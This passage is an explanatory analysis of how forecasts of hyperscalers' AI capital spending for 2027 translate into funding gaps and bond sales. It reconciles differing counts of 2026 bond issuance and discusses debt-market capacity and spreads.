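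Texas matters more because it has about 27% of the capacity already financed in the high-yield project market that JPMorgan studied, and about 78% of the future pipeline of the listed developers the bank tracks. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned for an immediate pause on new data centers. The listed developers are specialists such as Cipher and Galaxy, but a delay to their buildings can also delay a hyperscaler that plans to install its chips there.

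JPMorgan may slightly underestimate the risk to 2027 spending, because much of the building work for 2028 has to start that year. Barkin and colleagues expected the United States to add 62.2 GW in 2028, and work on most of that had not yet started. Goldman estimated that land and buildings cost about $12.6 billion per gigawatt, so a pause that held up 5 GW would delay as much as $63 billion of this spending, some of it due in late 2027. That is at most about 6% of the consensus, and part of the work could move elsewhere. JPMorgan expected Louisiana and North Dakota to attract more investment.

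### Investor resistance

Investors could slow spending sooner than permit delays could. Jefferies said in July that doubts about returns on AI capex had emerged and could intensify. The companies also had less spare cash, which made those doubts harder to ignore. Amazon's free cash flow over the twelve months to June was negative $7.6 billion, and Meta's second-quarter free cash flow fell by 91% to $784 million, according to the trade publication CFO Dive.

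According to S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), capex cycles peak when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it, which suggests what would end the current boom. In past cycles, spending often continued through higher interest rates before reaching that point. In the analysts' July consensus, the five companies' capex levels off at $1.15–1.19 trillion a year from 2028 to 2030 rather than falling.

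Existing commitments make a sudden drop in 2027 unlikely. *AI Credit*, from the rating agency KBRA, points to purchase and construction commitments and to a fast-growing total of leases that have not yet begun. Some of these will become capex even if bond buyers are unenthusiastic. The 2027 total would fall well below $1.0 trillion only if investors forced cuts early in the year, before the companies had taken delivery of most of the equipment.

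## Work out what each estimate implies for borrowing

A small difference between capex forecasts makes a large difference to the amount left to finance. If operating cash flow is $900 billion in 2027, capex of $1.08 trillion leaves a funding gap of $180 billion, and capex of $1.2 trillion leaves $300 billion. An 11% increase in capex therefore widens the gap by 67%. Bond sales will probably exceed either gap, because companies also borrow to repay old debt, pay shareholders and save for later spending.

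### The funding formula

Whatever a company spends in a year has to come from its business, its savings, its shareholders or its lenders:

New borrowing = capex + dividends + share buybacks + debt repayments − operating cash flow − cash drawn down − new equity

Suppose a company spends $120 billion on capex, pays $10 billion in dividends, buys back $15 billion of shares and repays $5 billion of maturing bonds. It needs $150 billion. If its business generates $100 billion, and it takes $10 billion from savings and sells $10 billion of new shares, it has to borrow the remaining $30 billion. Its debt grows by only $25 billion, because $5 billion of the new borrowing replaces the bonds it repaid.

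Capex in this formula should mean cash paid during the year, so the value of Microsoft's new finance leases has to be left out.

Cash drawn down can be negative, because a company can add to its cash during the year. For example, a company that sells $20 billion of bonds in 2026 to buy chips in 2027 holds the money as cash until it buys them. Its borrowing then looks too high for its 2026 capex and too low for its 2027 capex.

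These companies raised little new equity until 2026. In October, Meta sold $35 billion of shares as part of a $60 billion plan, according to the newsletter Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). A sale of that size would cover almost a fifth of a $180 billion gap.

### A worked example for 2027

Estrada reported in June that JPMorgan expected the hyperscalers' operating cash flow to pass $900 billion by 2027. The table subtracts $900 billion from the main capex forecasts and shows how the result changes if cash flow is 10% lower or higher. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

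| Forecast for 2027 | Capex | Gap if cash flow is 810 | Gap if cash flow is 900 | Gap if cash flow is 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferies, updated and with Oracle added | 1,010 | 200 | 110 | 20 |
| Bloomberg consensus, 31 July | 1,080 | 270 | 180 | 90 |
| JPMorgan, June | 1,100 | 290 | 200 | 110 |
| Goldman Sachs, September | 1,200 | 390 | 300 | 210 |
| S&P Global Ratings, including SpaceX | 1,300 | 490 | 400 | 310 |

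The gap between capex and cash flow is sensitive to small changes in either because it is much smaller than both. At the consensus estimate, capex is six times the gap, so a 1% increase in capex widens the gap by 6%. Cash flow is five times the gap, so a 1% shortfall in cash flow widens the gap by 5%. A bond buyer who studies only the capex forecasts therefore misses almost half the uncertainty in the gap.

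JPMorgan's cash flow figure of "over $900 billion" is a minimum, so the gaps in the middle column are upper estimates. If the bank expected $950 billion, the consensus gap would fall to $130 billion. The companies in JPMorgan's group are unnamed, and if Oracle isn't one of them, the table subtracts four companies' cash flow from five companies' capex.

The example omits everything in the formula except capex and operating cash flow, but the omitted items can be large. In July, Goldman expected the five companies to spend about $750 billion on capex in 2026 and generate $778 billion in operating cash flow, according to Murugaboopathy (2026) of Reuters. That would leave a surplus of $28 billion, but Goldman also expected the companies to sell about $250 billion of bonds. The surplus and the bond proceeds, about $278 billion in total, would go to shareholders, debt repayments, other investments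 and savings.

If those other uses of cash stayed at $278 billion in 2027, total borrowing would be $458 billion at the consensus capex and $578 billion at Goldman's, which is $120 billion, or 26%, higher. The 67% difference applies only to the capex that cash flow doesn't cover, so it overstates the effect on total bond sales.

Goldman's own forecast for 2027 bond sales was lower, at $400 billion. It said this was about 35% of capex, which implies capex of roughly $1.14 trillion. With other uses of cash unchanged, the companies would need operating cash flow of about $1.02 trillion to borrow only that much. Goldman may have expected that much cash flow, or expected the companies to cut buybacks and spend money they had borrowed in 2026.

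### Why the group total hides differences

A funding gap calculated for the whole group is the least that its members will need to raise, because one company's spare cash does not cover another's shortfall. Suppose Microsoft has $30 billion left after all its spending and Oracle is $60 billion short. Their combined gap is $30 billion, but Oracle still has to raise $60 billion.

TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* describes Microsoft as the only hyperscaler yet to raise long-term funding for its 2026–27 capex. Oracle, by contrast, has sharply increased its capex plans, and cover against its default costs much more. In March, the Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) found that default cover had become more expensive, especially for hyperscalers with lower ratings. Oracle is therefore more likely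 than Microsoft to fund an extra $10 billion of capex with bonds, and lenders will charge it more.

Adding chipmakers would hide even more of the differences between companies. A Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis paper examined ten large technology companies from 2018 to early 2026 and found that the data center builders were investing almost as much as their operating cash flow, while the chipmakers funded their expansion internally (reported in EconoTimes, *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says*, 2026).

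### Arete's $600 billion gap

In September, Jim Fontanelli of the research firm Arete told a conference that the four companies would spend $1.8 trillion on capex through 2028. That was about $600 billion more than the cash their underlying businesses would generate (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*).

The finding in the headline agrees with Goldman's forecast that capex will take 96% of the five companies' operating cash flow in 2026. Other estimates put capex above cash flow. *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh's (2026) study for the Brookings Institution, projected that the five companies' capex would exceed $800 billion and pass their combined operating cash flow for the first time. In October, EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms Face a Projected $93.4 Billion Cash Flow Gap* (2026) put the 2026 shortfall at $93.4 billion.

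Goldman's $28 billion surplus and that $93.4 billion shortfall differ by about $121 billion. If the October projection assumed capex of $800 billion, higher capex accounts for $50 billion of the difference and lower cash flow for the other $71 billion. So even for the current year, forecasters may disagree more about cash flow than about capex.

Arete's $600 billion is harder to interpret because its first year and method have to be inferred from the totals. It more likely covers 2027–2028 than 2026–2028. Spread over two years, the $1.8 trillion in spending comes to $900 billion a year, close to Jefferies' $870 billion for the same four companies in 2027. If the total included 2026, when the companies planned to spend about $730 billion, it would leave only about $535 billion a year for 2027 and 2028, and no other forecaster expected such a fall.

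On that reading, Arete expected the underlying businesses to generate $1.2 trillion over the two years. That averages $600 billion a year, well below Goldman's $778 billion for 2026, even allowing for Oracle. Arete may have left out cash from new AI services or deducted payments to shareholders.

Arete's figures of $900 billion of capex and $600 billion of cash leave a gap of $300 billion a year. The worked example for Goldman's capex forecast has the same gap, but the match is misleading because the example uses $1.2 trillion of capex and $900 billion of cash.

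### Why counts of 2026 bond sales differ

Counts of bonds already sold also range widely, though they should be easier to compare than forecasts. Vanguard strategist Baynes (2026) counted $132 billion through July. Jefferies counted $223 billion by early September, according to Free Press Journal. The table includes four other counts from the summer.

| Source of the count | Billions of dollars | Sold by | Issuers |
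|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | 132 | 31 July | Five companies |
| Aviva Investors | About 170 | 26 June | Hyperscalers |
| Reuters, from LSEG data | 194 | 7 July | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle |
| Jefferies | 223 | Early September | Hyperscalers |
| S&P Global | 225 | Midyear | Hyperscalers and related companies |
| TrendForce | 244 | 9 July | The four in the Reuters count, plus Nvidia and SpaceX |

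The estimates' different dates account for $29 billion of the $91 billion gap between Vanguard and Jefferies. Alphabet sold $29 billion of bonds in August, and adding that to the $194 billion in Murugaboopathy's Reuters analysis gives Jefferies' total of $223 billion. Jefferies and Reuters also give the same total for 2025, $108 billion, so they probably used the same data.

Bonds sold in currencies other than the dollar account for most or all of the remaining $62 billion. Vanguard's chart counts "gross U.S. bond issuance", while the larger totals appear to include bonds in euros, pounds and other currencies. Aviva Investors' *Bond voyage* (2026) found that more than a third of the roughly $170 billion sold by 26 June was not in US dollars. That leaves at most about $113 billion in dollars. Amazon's $25 billion sale in July brings the dollar total to about $138 billion at most, close to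 Vanguard's figure.

Baynes includes a century bond, which matures after 100 years, in the $132 billion, but TwentyFour Asset Management describes Alphabet's century bond as sterling debt. Baynes may have been describing the year's borrowing in general, since a worldwide count of $132 billion would be hard to reconcile with the other counts.

The foreign share has grown quickly. Subtracting Vanguard's 2025 total of $93 billion from the $108 billion leaves about $15 billion outside the US count, compared with $62 billion by July 2026. Some foreign buyers had few technology bonds before. In Canada, Amazon's and Alphabet's bonds sold well partly because the local market consisted mainly of financial and infrastructure companies, according to The Logic.

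TrendForce's *AI Capital Expenditure Floods the Bond Market* (2026) has the highest count, $244 billion, because it adds Nvidia and SpaceX to the companies in the Reuters analysis. Each sold $25 billion of bonds in the summer, which accounts for the whole difference from Reuters' $194 billion. Axios' *AI debt boom ramps up with Nvidia bond sale* (2026) reported that Nvidia originally planned to sell $20 billion, so a count that used the planned amount would be $5 billion lower.

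S&P's $225 billion, reported by Fortune (2026), is almost the same as Jefferies' $223 billion, but the two totals cover different periods and companies. S&P's stops at midyear and includes companies such as Nvidia, while Jefferies' runs about two months longer and counts only hyperscalers.

Full-year forecasts need the same checks. In March, Bank of America raised its forecast for hyperscaler bond sales from $140 billion to $175 billion, according to Quartz (2026). By June, JPMorgan expected $250 billion, with $150 billion in the United States and $100 billion abroad. By the end of July, Vanguard had counted sales equal to 88% of JPMorgan's US forecast.

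In November the Bank of England expected hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026 (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). The Bank counts SpaceX as a hyperscaler (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026). Without SpaceX's $25 billion, the forecast is about $280 billion, which is $30 billion more than Goldman and JPMorgan had expected in the summer.

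### Why totals for all AI debt are larger

Estimates of all AI-related debt sold in 2026 range from about $300 billion to more than $680 billion. The lower end is about what the hyperscalers alone were likely to borrow. Baynes's range of $300–570 billion also covers chipmakers, data-center developers and utilities, and it is wide because there is little agreement on which of their bonds count as AI debt.

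Estimates of AI borrowing depend heavily on the credit quality of the bonds they count. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts investment-grade AI bonds at about $368 billion and broader totals that include lower-rated bonds at $570–680 billion. A fund that is allowed to buy only investment-grade bonds should use the $368 billion figure.

The total of more than $680 billion comes from the US Federal Reserve, which measured debt tied to "advanced computing" up to October. It includes public bonds and bonds sold to large institutions under Rule 144A, which lets the borrower skip public registration. It excludes private placements that a company negotiates directly with a few investors. The Fed's total was already at least $81 billion above the $599 billion estimate for 2026, so its wider definition must add more debt than excluding those placements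 removes.

Estimates of these companies' share of borrowing also depend on which borrowers and which market are counted. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the Fed's finding that advanced computing accounted for about 31% of investment-grade debt sold by nonfinancial companies in 2026. The Bank of England put hyperscalers at about 8% of investment-grade corporate bond sales worldwide. The Fed counted more borrowers and compared them with a smaller market.

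Some figures describe debt outstanding, which includes bonds from earlier years. The Fed estimated outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing at more than $1.1 trillion. JPMorgan counted $576 billion of bonds from 31 issuers. Adding either figure to the year's bond sales would double-count the bonds sold in 2026.

Even the widest of these totals omits some borrowing. The building and power supply for a one-gigawatt AI campus cost about $13 billion, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's figures. If a joint venture borrows that $13 billion privately and leases the site to Meta, Meta's capex in the funding formula is $13 billion lower, even though the joint venture has borrowed the money. The BIS calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing".

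### How much more debt the market can hold

In August, JPMorgan estimated that hyperscalers could sell about $1.7 trillion of additional high-grade debt, according to ANI's *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026). The estimate measures how much more they could borrow before investors became more worried about lending too much to one company, not how much debt they could afford to repay.

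How long that room would last depends on the same capex forecasts. If the companies borrowed $180 billion a year on top of refinancing old bonds, they would use it up in about nine years, or in less than six at $300 billion a year. Adding the cost of dividends and buybacks would shorten both periods.

JPMorgan's own forecasts suggest that companies could use much of their borrowing capacity fairly soon. In June it expected high-grade companies to provide more than $2.1 trillion of data center financing over five years. That total is $400 billion more than the capacity estimate, though it may include borrowers other than hyperscalers.

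Bond buyers were more worried. Colby Stilson of Brown Advisory told Reuters that credit markets were already showing fatigue. John Queen of Capital Group told Chief Investment Officer that he avoids companies with a single source of revenue, because they would suffer most if AI fell short of expectations. Buyers who share Queen's approach may be willing to buy many more Amazon bonds but none from a more specialized borrower, a difference that a total of $1.7 trillion does not show.

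JPMorgan's report argued that spreads had widened because investors were pricing in faster bond sales, not because insurers had reached their limits. The bank and these buyers can both be right about the summer, because investors can demand higher yields long before they reach a limit. Goldman expected market saturation and issuer concentration to become tighter constraints as sales accelerated.

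Demand could run short first for long bonds. Of the bonds hyperscalers issued in 2025 and 2026, 41% had maturities beyond 15 years, compared with 16% for TwentyFour's broad corporate index. Insurers and pension funds are the natural buyers of such bonds, so how much more they can buy matters more than how much the whole market can. Life insurers also hold some of the riskier debt that finances data centers, according to the Fed. An insurer that counts a project leased to Meta as exposure to Meta has less room for Meta's own bonds.

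The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another. Limits on lending to single companies would not capture this danger. In September, the Bank had put global debt used to finance AI investment at $450 billion, double the level of a year earlier, as Oral (2026) reported in *İngiltere Merkez Bankası’ndan AI ve borç uyarısı*.

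Suppose a hyperscaler owns shares in an AI developer, rents computing power to it and guarantees its lease on another data center. If the developer fails, the hyperscaler loses its investment and a customer, and has to honor the guarantee. An insurer could hold the hyperscaler's bonds and the data center's debt, each within its limit, and still lose money on both.

The Bank of England put the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. This includes existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The Fed's figures for seven companies, including Nvidia and Broadcom but not SpaceX, give a similar total, with more than $3 trillion of commitments and over $800 billion of debt expected by the end of the year. Neither total can be compared with JPMorgan's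 $1.7 trillion, because most of these commitments will never become bonds.

JPMorgan's estimate is plausible while investors remain willing to lend. The central banks' warnings are a reason not to rely on it after a shock, when investors may lower their limits just as companies need to borrow.

### Whether bond prices respond to capex estimates

Large bond sales can lower bond prices. Amazon's $25 billion sale in July widened the spread on one of its existing 30-year bonds by about 20 basis points, according to the investment firm Sage Advisory. The Reuters analysis found that the typical concession on new hyperscaler bonds rose from 2.25 basis points in 2025 to 12 in 2026.

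Evidence that bond investors responded to capex estimates is indirect. JPMorgan's explanation of the wider spreads implies that investors were anticipating future bond sales, which would be hard to do without some view of capex. But this is the bank's interpretation, and spreads also widened for other reasons. Between 12 June and 31 July the consensus for 2027 capex rose by $160 billion, but in roughly the same weeks Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX sold $75 billion of bonds, so spreads would probably have widened even if no analyst had changed a forecast.

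The Reuters analysis also found that 78 of the 91 hyperscaler bonds sold in 2026 had higher yields on 28 July than at issue, with a median rise of 22 basis points. Because yields also rise when Treasury yields do, only the change in spreads could show a response to the companies' plans. Median spreads on new bonds were about 10 basis points wider than in 2025, for both short and very long maturities. On $250 billion of bonds, that adds $250 million a year in interest, which is very little compared with $750 billion of capex.

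A better test would compare each company's spread just before and after a change in its guidance, and subtract the movement in bonds with the same rating. In July 2026, for example, Amazon raised its capex plan by $20 billion, which increased its need for cash, while Microsoft's accounting change lowered its figure by $15 billion without reducing the cash it needed. If investors respond to cash needs rather than headline capex figures, Amazon's spread should have widened and Microsoft's should have barely moved. But both companies reported revenue and cash flow at the same time, so even that result would not prove that the capex figures were responsible.
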